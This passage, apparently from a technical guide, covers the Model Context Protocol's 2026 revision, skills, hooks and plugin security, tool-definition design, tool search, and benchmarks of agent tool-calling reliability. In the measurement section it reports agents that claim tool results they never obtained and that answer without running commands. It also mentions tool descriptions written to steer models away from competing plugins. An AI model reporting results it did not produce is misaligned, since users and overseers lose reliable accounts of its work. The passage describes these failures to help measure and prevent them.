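A tool without hints counts as potentially dangerous. A host might run a read-only tool without asking the user and show a warning before running a destructive one.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. When such hints were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what use a host could make of information it can't trust. As a compromise, the maintainers kept the hints but required hosts to distrust them unless they trust the server. A March 2026 post on the MCP blog advises hosts to enforce any guarantees through a sandbox or network rules. A server's name doesn't prove its identity either, and the MCP software reference for Python allows the name to be used only for display, logging and debugging.

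Hints are most useful where one organisation runs both the server and the host, or where somebody reviews them. OpenAI's directory requires developers to set three of the four hints and justify each setting, and wrong or missing hints are a common reason for rejection. Elsewhere, according to the March post, many servers provide no hints, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. Developers of autonomous agents tend to find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while companies want additional kinds of hint.

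### What changed on 28 July 2026

The trace above follows the version of MCP dated 28 July 2026, the largest revision since the protocol's launch. Under the previous version, from November 2025, the client had to open a session before it could call anything. It sent an `initialize` request with its version and capabilities, and the server returned a session ID that every later request had to include.

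This caused trouble for busy servers. If the billing service ran three copies of its server behind a load balancer, only the copy that opened a session had a record of it. The operator had to route each client to the same copy every time or give all three a shared store of sessions. Now each request carries its own version and capabilities in `_meta`, so any copy can answer it. A client that wants to know a server's capabilities in advance can call a new method, `server/discover`.

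Some services still need to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. The server now returns an identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. In the specification's example, `create_basket` returns `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model passes this string to `add_item`. In their Model Context Protocol blog post on the release candidate, the maintainers argue that this often works better than hidden sessions because the model can combine handles from several tools, but they give no measurements. The model now has to copy each handle correctly, and a harness that trims old results may delete one the agent still needs. The server also has to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle.

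**Headers.** The method and the tool's name now appear in HTTP headers as well as in the body. A gateway, the server through which a company routes its traffic, can therefore block `create_charge` without reading the body. Servers have to reject a request whose headers and body don't match, since otherwise a client could name a harmless tool in the header and `create_charge` in the body. A server can also ask clients to put individual arguments in headers. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) gives the example of a database query whose region appears in a header. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now looks after MCP, considers these argument headers underrated. Every machine along the route can read them, so they shouldn't contain passwords or personal data.

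**Tool lists.** The `ttlMs` value of 300,000 in the trace lets the client reuse the tool list for five minutes, and `cacheScope` indicates whether different users may share a stored copy. Servers should also list their tools in the same order each time, because model providers can reuse earlier computation only when the beginning of an input stays the same. A client may work with an outdated definition until the time runs out, unless it subscribes to change notices.

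**Questions to the user.** Servers used to send questions over a connection that stayed open. Now they return the question and the client retries the request, as in the trace, so a different copy of the server can handle the second request. Supabase, a database company, wanted its tools to ask before running a query that deletes data, but this was difficult under the old rules because its server kept no sessions. Information such as `requestState` now passes through the client, so the server must check that nobody has tampered with it.

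Model Context Protocol clients can no longer resume a broken response stream. According to the protocol's changelog, a break now loses the request in progress, and the client has to send it again under a new ID. Because the ID changes, the billing server can't use it to recognise a repeated charge, so a tool like `create_charge` should accept an idempotency key as an argument.

The revision also marks several features for removal:

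| Feature | What it did | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | Told the server which folders to work in | Tool arguments or server settings |
| Sampling | Let a server request text from the host's model | The server calls a model provider itself |
| Logging | Sent log messages to the client | The standard error channel, or OpenTelemetry, a monitoring standard |
| HTTP+SSE | The original remote connection | The current HTTP connection |
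| Dynamic Client Registration | Let a client register itself with a login service | A published document that describes the client |

They will keep working for at least twelve months. Sampling let a server use a model the user was already paying for, so its replacement moves that cost to the server's operator.

Two functions are now in optional extensions. Tasks lets a server answer a call with an identifier for a long job, and the client then checks the job's progress. MCP Apps lets a server supply an interactive page that the host displays in an isolated frame. A third extension was still a draft in November 2026. It would send files directly to storage so that the model handles only their names and sizes.

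The maintainers admit that the revision breaks existing software, particularly servers that depend on session IDs. They froze its content on 21 May so that developers had ten weeks to test it. The official toolkits for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported it on the day of release. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) announces two versions a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027.

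### Skills and hooks

An MCP server gives the model a tool but little guidance on how a particular company wants its work done. Agent skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and other agents have adopted, fill this gap. A skill is a folder with a text file of instructions, and it can also contain scripts and templates. A short one for the billing agent might be:

```markdown
---
name: month-end-billing
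description: Use when the user wants to charge open invoices at the end of a month.
---
1. List the open invoices.
2. Leave out any invoice with a dispute note.
3. Show the user the total and wait for approval.
4. Call create_charge once per invoice.
```

At first the model receives only the name and description. If a request matches the description, the model reads the rest. A long procedure therefore uses few tokens until the agent needs it.

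OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a public registry called ClawHub, where users can install skills with a single command. One of these, *MCP Best Practices*, is for programmers, and its description lists more than a dozen situations that should trigger it, such as building a server or handling errors. A copy from the spring of 2026 lists the November 2025 version of MCP as current. An agent that followed it today would build servers around sessions, which MCP no longer has.

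Skills are only input text, like AutoGPT's prompt, so the model can skip the step about waiting for approval. A hook is more dependable because the harness runs it whenever its event occurs. In Claude Code, a hook can be a script that the harness runs before each command. The script receives the command as JSON and can block it and send the model the reason. Such a script is a good place for the checks against records described earlier, or for the 500-dollar limit.

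Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, loads plugins into its own process, much as AutoGPT did. It replaces the paired methods with one function that registers whatever the plugin needs:

```python
def register(ctx):
    ctx.register_tool(name="create_charge", toolset="billing",
                      schema=CHARGE_SCHEMA, handler=create_charge)
    ctx.register_hook("post_tool_call", log_call)
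```

According to Nous Research's *Build a Hermes Plugin*, Hermes runs this function once at startup. The hook in the last line then runs after every tool call, including calls to tools from other plugins.

### Where the code runs and who can change it

| Design | Where the code runs | What it can see | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT or Hermes plugin | In the agent's process | Whatever the agent can, including keys and other plugins' commands | Whoever updates the files |
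| ChatGPT plugin of 2023 | On the provider's servers | The arguments the model sends | The provider, at any time |
| Remote MCP server | On the provider's servers | Arguments, the user's login for that service, answers to its questions | The provider, at any time |
| Local MCP server | In a separate process on the user's machine | The same messages, plus any files and keys the user's account can open | Whoever updates the package |
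| Skill | The agent's shell runs any scripts | Its text can direct every tool the agent has | Whoever updates the files |
| Claude Code hook | In a separate process on the user's machine | Every event it registers for, plus the user's files and keys | Whoever updates the files |

MCP's separation of servers covers messages but not file access. A local server can't request the conversation from the host, but if the host saves conversations in a folder that the user's account can open, the server's process can read them. Sandboxing the server would prevent this. Packaged plugins carry the same risk. Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, warns that installing one gives third-party code full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, where developers often keep their keys.

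A remote server has no access to the user's disk, but its provider can change it at any time. The user gets fixes automatically, and would get a harmful change the same way. A local server's files stay the same until someone updates them. Some users give up this advantage by starting local servers with a command that downloads the newest version each time.

Directory operators try to control quality by reviewing plugins. Cursor's *Marketplace security* promises a manual check of every plugin before listing. Most of Cursor's plugins consist of text files and scripts. A company's list of blocked MCP servers also applies to servers inside a plugin. OpenAI verifies developers' identities and rejects tools with names such as `pick_me`, descriptions meant to steer the model away from other plugins, and tools that request the whole conversation. Neither review can prevent later changes to the code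 behind a remote server, although OpenAI may remove a plugin that later breaks the rules. The section on hostile plugins covers how attackers have used these gaps.

### Is a protocol needed at all?

MCP has spread widely. The release announcement on the Model Context Protocol blog reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the four main toolkits, and more than a billion in total for each of the TypeScript and Python versions. Automated systems download such packages every time they rebuild a program, so the number of users is far smaller. A figure from Honeycomb, a monitoring company with an MCP server, is closer to actual use. Agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month. Neither number shows that these connections needed a protocol, and a coding agent with a shell could charge Rosa without one:

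```bash
billing charge --customer C-1042 --invoice INV-118 --amount-cents 4000
```

Models are trained on many shell commands, and they can look up an unfamiliar program's options by running its help command. A shell command can also filter a long result before it reaches the model, and it doesn't require loading tool definitions into the context window in advance, where they take up a lot of space if there are many servers. If the billing company already has a command-line program or a documented web API, an MCP server adds maintenance and may offer only part of what the API can do. The success of mini-SWE-agent with only a shell supports this view for coding. The July revision of MCP arguably supports it too, since an MCP call is now close to an ordinary web request.

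Supporters of MCP often argue that a shared protocol reduces the number of implementations needed. Connecting 10 agents to 100 services takes 1,000 separate connectors, but only 110 implementations if each agent and each service implements the protocol once. However, a command-line program is also a shared interface, and a model that can read its documentation doesn't need a connector to use it.

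Logins and permissions are a better argument for MCP. Many assistants, such as ChatGPT on a phone, don't give the model a shell on the user's machine. When the model does have a shell, the `billing` program needs a key it can access, and the agent can then do anything the key permits. With a remote MCP server, the client can keep the login from the model, and the server can leave `create_charge` off the tool list for users who may not make payments. The harness also receives each command by name, so it can allow `get_invoice` but hold `create_charge` for approval, which is much harder with shell commands.

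Like MCP, an ordinary web API can keep logins separate and name its operations, as ChatGPT's plugins did in 2023. MCP adds standard ways to return errors a model can use, label risky tools and ask the user a question during a call. Its bigger advantage is that many hosts already support these conventions.

The complaint about tokens has more to do with how the model issues its calls than with MCP. Letting the model call MCP tools from a program saved Rai's agents most of their tokens, and the host can still check each call by name.

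An MCP server adds little for a coding agent that has a sandboxed shell and a good command-line program for the job. A developer who writes both the agent and the tool can define the function directly in the harness. MCP is worth the extra work when the agent and the tool belong to different organisations and the agent acts on its users' accounts, because the developer would otherwise have to build login, approval and tool discovery separately for each service.

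## Describing tools and managing a large set of them

A model never receives a tool's code, so it depends on the tool's definition. If the definition doesn't specify that amounts are in cents, the model may send an amount in dollars, and the call can still satisfy the schema.

### A weak definition and a better one

Suppose the billing service had published this definition, written here in the format of Anthropic's interface:

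```json
{
  "name": "charge",
  "description": "Creates a charge.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "user": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"}
    }
  }
}
```

Asked to charge Rosa for invoice 118, a model might write `{"user": "Rosa", "amount": 40}`. The command doesn't identify the invoice, the company may have two customers called Rosa, and 40 could mean dollars or cents. A better definition removes all three problems:

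```json
{
  "name": "billing_create_charge",
  "description": "Charge a customer's saved card for one open invoice. The money moves immediately. Do not use this to email an invoice (billing_send_invoice) or to return money (billing_create_refund). Returns the ID of the charge.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "ID from billing_find_customer, such as C-1042. Not a name."
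      },
      "invoice_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Invoice number with its prefix, such as INV-118."
      },
      "amount_cents": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
        "description": "Amount in cents. 4000 means $40.00."
      }
    },
    "required": ["customer_id", "invoice_id", "amount_cents"]
  },
  "input_examples": [
    {"customer_id": "C-1042", "invoice_id": "INV-118", "amount_cents": 4000}
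  ]
}
```

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends describing a tool as one would to a new colleague, including the conventions that experienced staff take for granted. The prefix `billing_` groups the tool with others from the same service. The description names the two tools a model is most likely to confuse with this one. Anthropic reports that models are especially likely to choose the wrong tool when names are as similar as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. The example at the end shows a complete set of arguments, which helps most when a tool has many optional or nested fields.

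The better definition takes about 220 tokens and the weak one about 45.

### What better definitions change

Weak tool descriptions are common. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, used language models to grade the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. At least one defect appeared in 97.1% of the descriptions, and 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly. The whole description of PayPal's official `create_invoice` tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

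Argument names can decide which tool a model picks. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, offered five models a choice between two tools for sending email, which differed only in their arguments:

| Change to one of the two tools | Share of requests that went to it |
|---|---|
| `to` becomes `receiver` | 35–51% |
| `to` becomes `recipient_id` | 1–10% |
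| It gains an optional `cc` field, and the request mentions no copy | 45–63% |
| It gains `cc`, and the request asks for a copy to someone | 100% |
| It gains `cc`, `to` becomes `recipient_id`, and the request asks for a copy | 53–67% for three of the models |

The requests contained email addresses, and `recipient_id` looks like a field for an internal number. Adding the same explanation of the field to both tools removed the drop. Anthropic recommends the name `user_id` over `user`, which is good advice only if the tool needs an ID. In the last row, three models sent between 33% and 47% of the requests to a tool that could not add the copy.

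The order in which tools are listed also affects which one a model chooses. In one study, when two tools for placing orders differed only in their names, all five models chose the one listed first at least 92% of the time. A comparison of two definitions should therefore test each one in both positions. The models in this study did little or no reasoning before the call, so they may choose more carefully in an agent that reasons first.

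In *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues took groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote one server's description in each group. GPT-4o-mini chose the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The test measured only which server the model chose. That matters to a company that wants agents to use its server, but a user gains nothing if all five do the job equally well.

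Hasan and colleagues had a language model rewrite tool descriptions, then ran four agents on 231 tasks to measure how many they completed. The success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points across the models, but it fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area. The median number of steps rose by 67%.

For three of the models, the results with the original descriptions came from an earlier study, so other differences between the test runs may have affected the comparison. Only Qwen3-Next-80B ran with both versions. Its success rate rose from 15.6% to 21.2%, and its average number of steps fell from 9.5 to 7.0. It received a shorter rewrite without examples or explanations of the arguments, so the other models' extra steps might come from the longer text or from the use of the earlier study's results.

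Longer tool descriptions can help on some tasks and hurt on others. On 40 finance tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 57.5% with the full rewrite and 67.5% with only the purpose and usage guidelines. On location tasks, the full rewrite did better, at 31.0% against 20.0%. Removing the examples made no statistically significant difference in the five combinations tested. Anthropic, however, reports that examples raised accuracy from 72% to 90% in an internal test of complex arguments, where examples help most.

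### The schema-first pilot

The pilot study *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, March 2026) tested whether the form of a tool definition matters when its content stays the same. Sigdel and Baral wrote one specification for each tool and generated a prose description and a JSON Schema from it. The agent received the prose in one condition and the schema in another. In a third, it received the schema and, whenever it sent an invalid command, a detailed message about the faulty field. The agent had to diagnose software faults from logs, settings and code within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

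| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid commands | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid commands that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid commands that did not advance the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Schemas reduced misuse of the interface by about a third, but misuse of meaning more than tripled. Runs were limited to seven steps on average, and the three kinds of error totaled 6.9 per run with prose descriptions and 6.8 with schemas, so almost every step failed. Schemas mostly replaced invalid commands with useless ones. Some of the increase in useless commands is automatic, because only a valid command can count as valid but useless.

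The study had 276 scored runs, but they covered only eight tasks and one model with 0.5 billion parameters. Each task ran with three random seeds, but the software always chose the most probable token, so the repeats may have added little. The results are reasonable evidence that this model followed schemas better than prose. They can't show whether schemas help an agent complete tasks, because this model solved no tasks in any condition. Detailed error messages may still help a more capable model, since they helped the agents that used StateMirror.

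### What 200 definitions cost

Suppose an agent has 200 tools, each with a 400-token definition. The definitions take up 80,000 tokens before the user's request, or 40% of a 200,000-token context window. Since the harness resends them on every round, a 20-round task uses 1.6 million input tokens on definitions alone. A search step that loads only five definitions uses 2,000 tokens, plus about 500 for the search tool's definition, the query and an extra model call.

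Real definitions are often longer than 400 tokens. Anthropic describes a set-up in which 58 tools from five servers took about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 per tool. Slack's 11 tools alone took 21,000. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud, 2026) reports that 120 tools for managing networks took over 166,000 tokens with Qwen models, or about 1,400 each. The token count also depends on the model. In the paper's tests, a prompt with 60 tools took 27,100 tokens with GPT-5.2 and 92,924 with Claude Opus 4.5.

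Prompt caching lowers the price because the provider charges less for the beginning of an input when it can reuse earlier computation. With caching in nine of ten rounds, Alibaba's 60-tool agent cost an estimated $1.00 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.09 with GPT-5.2. But cached definitions still take up the same space in the context window.

### Does a longer list make models choose worse?

Li and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud tested Qwen3.6-plus on ToolBench, a public collection of tools. It chose the right tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 and 78.2% of the time from a list of 640. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude's choices start to get worse at 30 to 50 tools. In *JTPRO* (2026), agents with more tools did worse mainly because they chose the wrong tool, while their arguments mostly stayed accurate. Rewriting the agent's instructions and the tool definitions together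 raised o3-mini's overall success by 13.2 points with 1,000 tools.

*InData* (2025) found that large models answered data-analysis questions better with all 100 tools than with a short list of only the tools they needed. The short list came from one verified solution per question, so the full list may have offered other ways to reach the answer. Small models did better with the short list. On easy questions, xLAM-1B scored 11.1% with all the tools and 42.8% with the short list.

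The similarity of tools probably causes more trouble than their number. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that growing a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy, and attributes this to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions. A builder should therefore look for overlapping tools before worrying about the total.

### Fewer and broader tools

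The simplest remedy is to merge tools. Anthropic suggests replacing `list_users`, `list_events` and `create_event` with a single `schedule_event` that finds a free time and books it. Similarly, `get_customer_context` can return a customer's details, recent transactions and notes together. Merging shortens the list of tools and saves rounds, because the model no longer has to carry results from one command to the next.

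Merging makes the tools less flexible, since a model with only `schedule_event` can't check someone's calendar without making a booking. It also makes approval harder. A harness can run `list_events` freely and require the user's approval for `create_event`, but it has to allow or hold `schedule_event` as a whole, unless the tool has its own confirmation step before booking.

Alibaba's engineers took the opposite approach. They turned each operation of their existing services into exactly one tool, so that each had a narrow and clear purpose. They used search to keep the list of tools short.

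### Loading definitions on demand

With tool search, the model receives a definition only when it needs it. In Anthropic's version, this works as follows:

1. The developer sends all the definitions and marks most of them `defer_loading: true`.
2. The model receives the search tool and the few unmarked definitions.
3. When it needs something else, it writes a search command, for example for "refund".
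4. The service compares the query with the names, descriptions and arguments of all the tools and picks the three to five best matches.
5. It adds their full definitions to the conversation.
6. The model chooses one and calls it.

Anthropic offers two kinds of tool search. One matches text patterns, and the other, BM25, ranks tools by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Neither can match "give the money back" to `create_refund` unless the tool's definition contains some of the same words. Embedding search can match them without shared words because it represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, but it may miss an exact product name.

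Alibaba's system runs both BM25 and embedding search and combines the two rankings:

score = 1 / (k + rank by words) + 1 / (k + rank by meaning)

The constant k reduces the advantage of ranking first. With k = 60, a tool that ranks second by word match and third by meaning scores 1/62 + 1/63 ≈ 0.032. A tool that ranks first in one list and doesn't appear in the other scores only 1/61 ≈ 0.016.

*Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) tested embedding search alone on a smaller set. The published results are as follows:

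| Source | Test | Tokens without and with search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal tests with more than 50 MCP tools for tokens and "large tool libraries" for accuracy | 77,000 and 8,700 before work begins | Claude Opus 4: 49% without search, 74% with it. Claude Opus 4.5: 79.5% and 88.1% |
| Li and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud | Cloud requests for tokens, with 372 tools in the list or 15 found by search. A catalogue of 3,616 tools for accuracy | 505,860 and 21,220 per request | 81.6% with search. The full list did not fit |
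| *Semantic Tool Discovery* | 121 MCP tools | Over 99% fewer with search | With one tool loaded, it was the right one 92.1% of the time |

Alibaba's agent also took an average of 6.2 seconds to choose a tool, compared with 55.7 seconds when choosing from the full list. Claude Opus 4.5 gained much less from search than the older Opus 4, which suggests that newer models handle long lists better. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tools in its accuracy tests, so the results are hard to apply to a particular agent.

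The main risk is that the search misses the right tool, because the model can't call a tool whose definition it never received. With 3,616 tools, Alibaba's combined search included the right one in its 15 results 98.2% of the time, compared with 83.1% for embeddings alone and 67.7% for BM25 alone. The final choice was right in only 81.6% of cases, so most errors came from choosing the wrong tool among the 15.

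Search does worse when a task needs several tools. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), a single embedding-based search found 49% of the needed tools in a library of 4,000 and 45% in one of 8,000. Letting a small model search repeatedly raised these figures to 60% and 54%, and training the model to search raised them further.

Loading tools on demand can also break prompt caching. Definitions normally come at the beginning of the input, so a harness that changes which ones are included each round forces the provider to recompute everything after the change. Anthropic avoids this by leaving the beginning unchanged and appending newly found definitions to the conversation. It builds the grammar for strict mode from the complete set of tools, so strict mode still works with tools loaded on demand.

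Each search adds a round. Anthropic also warns that when the harness shortens a long conversation, the agent loses the tool definitions it had found and has to search for them again. With fewer than about ten tools, loading everything is usually faster. With a larger set, the developer should keep the three to five most used tools permanently loaded and list the available kinds of tools in the agent's instructions to guide its searches.

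### Instructions in stages

Skills apply the same idea to instructions. Suppose an agent has 50 procedures of 2,000 tokens each. Loading all of them would take 100,000 tokens, but loading only a 40-token name and description for each would take 2,000. Even after opening a procedure, the model can leave attached templates or reference files unopened until a step requires them.

A skill's short description determines whether the agent follows its procedure. If the skill for month-end billing mentions only "open invoices" and the user asks to "collect what customers owe us", the model may not load the skill and would then miss its rule about leaving out disputed invoices. It could still find `billing_create_charge` and charge those customers. A rule that must always apply therefore belongs in the harness or the tool.

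### Programs that return only the final value

Tool search reduces the space that tool definitions take up, but tool results can take up even more. Calling the tools from a program keeps their results out of the context window. In Anthropic's travel-budget example, this reduces 200 kilobytes of expense data (about 57,000 tokens) to 1 kilobyte (300 tokens).

Anthropic also reports small gains in accuracy, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of information retrieval and from 46.5% to 51.2% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. A program adds up 2,000 numbers more reliably than a model that reads them all.

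Writing a program doesn't by itself shorten the list of definitions, because the agent still needs to know which functions the program can call. Felendler and colleagues describe agents that solve this by keeping the definitions in files. After receiving a request, the agent looks through the files and opens only the relevant ones.

The drawback is that the model can no longer detect anything odd in the data. If one hotel bill appears twice in the expense records, a model reading them might detect the duplicate, but a program that only adds up the amounts would report that the employee had overspent. The developer can reduce this risk by having the program check for duplicates and print a few sample rows with the total.

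## Measuring how reliably an agent uses its tools

Better definitions and a shorter list of tools should help an agent, but a developer can only find out by testing it. Most of the evidence is in the harness's log. Here is the log of a run in which the billing agent charged Rosa for invoice 118:

```text
1 call    billing_find_customer  {"name": "Rosa"}
1 result  {"customer_id": "C-1042"}
2 call    billing_get_invoice    {"invoice_id": "INV-118"}
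2 result  {"customer_id": "C-1042", "amount_cents": 4000, "status": "open"}
3 call    billing_create_charge  {"customer_id": "C-1042", "invoice_id": "INV-118", "amount_cents": 4000}
3 result  {"charge_id": "ch_5521"}
```

The agent then told the user that it had charged Rosa $40.00. A tester can observe nine kinds of failure in such a log:

| Failure | How it appears in the log |
|---|---|
| Malformed command | The arguments stop at `"amount_cents": 40`, and a parse error follows |
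| Invented tool | A call to `billing_charge_card`, which is not on the tool list |
| Wrong tool | `billing_send_invoice` runs without an error, and Rosa gets an email instead of a charge |
| Wrong argument | `"amount_cents": 40` in a call that succeeds |
| Needless call | The user asks what "open invoice" means, and the agent looks up INV-118 |
| Missing call | The log ends after step 2 |
| Wrong order | `billing_create_charge` comes before `billing_get_invoice` |
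| Ignored error | Step 3 returns "card declined", and the agent goes on to email a receipt |
| Claimed result that no tool returned | The answer mentions charge `ch_7730`, which appears in no result |

Software can detect malformed commands and invented tools from the log and the tool list alone. The tester has to record the correct tool and arguments in advance to detect wrong ones. Wrong arguments are easy to miss because nothing in the log looks unusual. Yin Li's restaurant orders, for example, satisfied their schema but were wrong.

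The log should also record whether the harness ran each command, because a model can write one that never runs. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 mostly older models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shop tools. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported a tool's result without having run any tool. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model ran no tool, the model had written a command and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness accepted the answer and skipped the command. A harness can prevent this by stopping generation at the end of each command.

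The scoring method matters as much as the log. Gurram first scored the answers by looking for words from a reference text, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got 63.4%. When software checked the calls, their arguments, the resulting data and the values in the answer, the same runs scored 5.6%. The model had run no tool in 94% of them, but its answers mentioned the right city or event.

### The Berkeley leaderboard

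*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* covers single and parallel commands, requests where the model should not call any function, and tasks that take several steps. For simple tasks, the grader parses the model's command into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and compares each part with the accepted answers. Because the grader doesn't run the functions, the test can include thousands of them. In the multi-step tasks, the commands run on simulated systems, and the grader compares the resulting state with the expected one.

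Scores depend on which tasks a tester picks. The recent models in Patel and colleagues' comparison averaged 78.6% with JSON commands. MiniMax-M2.7 passed 25 of 50 longer tasks.

The grader also makes mistakes. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts read the complete logs of 496 runs from four benchmarks and judged whether the agent had succeeded. They disagreed with the official verdict on 18.5% of all runs and on 20% of the 200 from BFCL. Of MiniMax's 25 failures, 20 were mismatches between the actual and expected state. Some of these were real failures, such as when the agent left out an action, but others came from punctuation or from fields unrelated to the request. The grader also stopped some runs before the agent could correct an earlier step.

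Several of the researchers work for a company that has built a competing benchmark, and they used only one model per test, so their examples are easier to trust than their exact percentages.

### τ-bench and its successors

τ-bench, whose name stands for tool-agent-user, tests whole conversations. One language model plays a customer with a goal, such as returning two items. The agent has to follow the company's written policy and use tools that read and change a database. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail part has 500 customers, 1,000 orders, 15 tools and 115 tasks, and the airline part has 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. At the end, the software compares the database with a known goal state and checks whether the agent told the customer what it had to, such as a price. The agent can take any route to that state.

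The next version, τ²-bench, added phone support, where the customer also has tools and the agent must explain how to use them. *𝜏³-Bench*, which the customer-service company Sierra released in March 2026, added voice calls and a bank with 698 internal documents. Some of the bank's tools appear only in these documents. At launch, the best model solved about 25% of the banking tasks, and about 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed.

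Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, published scores for the older parts in October while preparing a Japanese version. These are averages of three runs in English:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Phone support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.7% | 50.9% | 52.0% |
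| *Qwen3.5-4B, original scoring* | *93.3%* | *85.3%* | *98.7%* |

The last two rows come from a scoring fault. The original software treats empty replies and malformed commands as technical problems. It retries them up to three times and, if they persist, leaves the run out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with empty replies, so its 93.3% excludes those runs. Yano and colleagues count such runs as failures.

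They also found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, for example, the customer's instructions did not specify which of several cards to use, so the agent had to guess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1% on the airline tasks that needed no repair and 27.8% on those that did. Much of the gap between 87% and 100% is therefore due to faulty tasks. On the Japanese version, which includes the repairs, Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score, with 90.7%, 84.5% and 99.4%.

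The simulated customer can also cause a run to fail. GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 Japanese retail runs, and a language model that reviewed the failures attributed 36 to the customer and 23 to the agent.

Vaghasiya and colleagues found that τ²-bench can fail an agent that did the task correctly and pass one that did not. In one task, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the others cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader checked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without processing either return. The agent still passed because the expected result was an unchanged database.

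### Tests on MCP servers

Tests such as LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas give an agent tools from many MCP servers. Real services change, and a request may have several good answers, so these tests usually rely on a language model as judge. In MCP-Atlas, the judge checks how many claims from a reference answer the agent's answer covers. For each of its 95 tasks, LiveMCPBench makes two model calls, one to list the key points a good solution should include and one to judge the agent's actions and answer using that list.

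The experts disagreed with the verdict in 13.5% of the MCP-Atlas cases and 30.5% of the LiveMCPBench cases. Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent, MiniMax-M2.7. Its scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of the variation comes from the scorer, which writes new key points every time and so can judge the same behaviour against a stricter list in one run than in another. Storing one reviewed list per task would remove this source of variation.

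But the small number of tasks may explain much of the spread. If the agent had an independent 69.4% chance of passing each of 95 tasks, luck alone would give its score a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so a five-point lead in a single run of such a test is weak evidence that one model is better.

### At least once, or every time

Benchmarks summarise repeated attempts at a task in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

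pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, pass@8 is above 99.99% and pass^8 is 43%. Pass@k suits work where someone can check the attempts and keep the best, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Pass^k is more informative for an agent that charges customers, because it gets only one attempt per customer. CAR-bench ranks competing agents by pass^3 and gives a task credit only if all three attempts succeed.

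A tester who has run a task n times, with c successes, can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a task with 4 successes in 5 runs, pass^3 is 4/10, or 40%. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

This average can't be calculated from the overall success rate. Two agents might both succeed in 90% of attempts on ten tasks. If the first has a 90% chance on every task, its pass^8 is 43%. If the second always solves nine of the tasks and never solves the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is much easier to work with, because a developer can find the task it fails and block that task or hand it to a person.

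### Fifty steps at 98%

The same arithmetic applies to the steps within one task. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each step right, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them, its chance of getting fifty steps right is 0.98^50, or 36%. To have a 90% chance, it would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time.

Unlike this model, real agents correct some of their errors. If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance of finishing correctly becomes (1 − 0.02 × (1 − r))^50. That is 61% if it repairs half of them and 90% if it repairs nine out of ten. Error messages that lead to a better command, such as those in StateMirror, raise r, so an agent that often writes bad commands can still finish long tasks.

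Errors can also cause more errors. When the model in Hoang's travel agent copied out every table itself, an error in one table made an error in the next turn's table more likely. Filtering the stored records instead avoided this, because each turn started from correct data.

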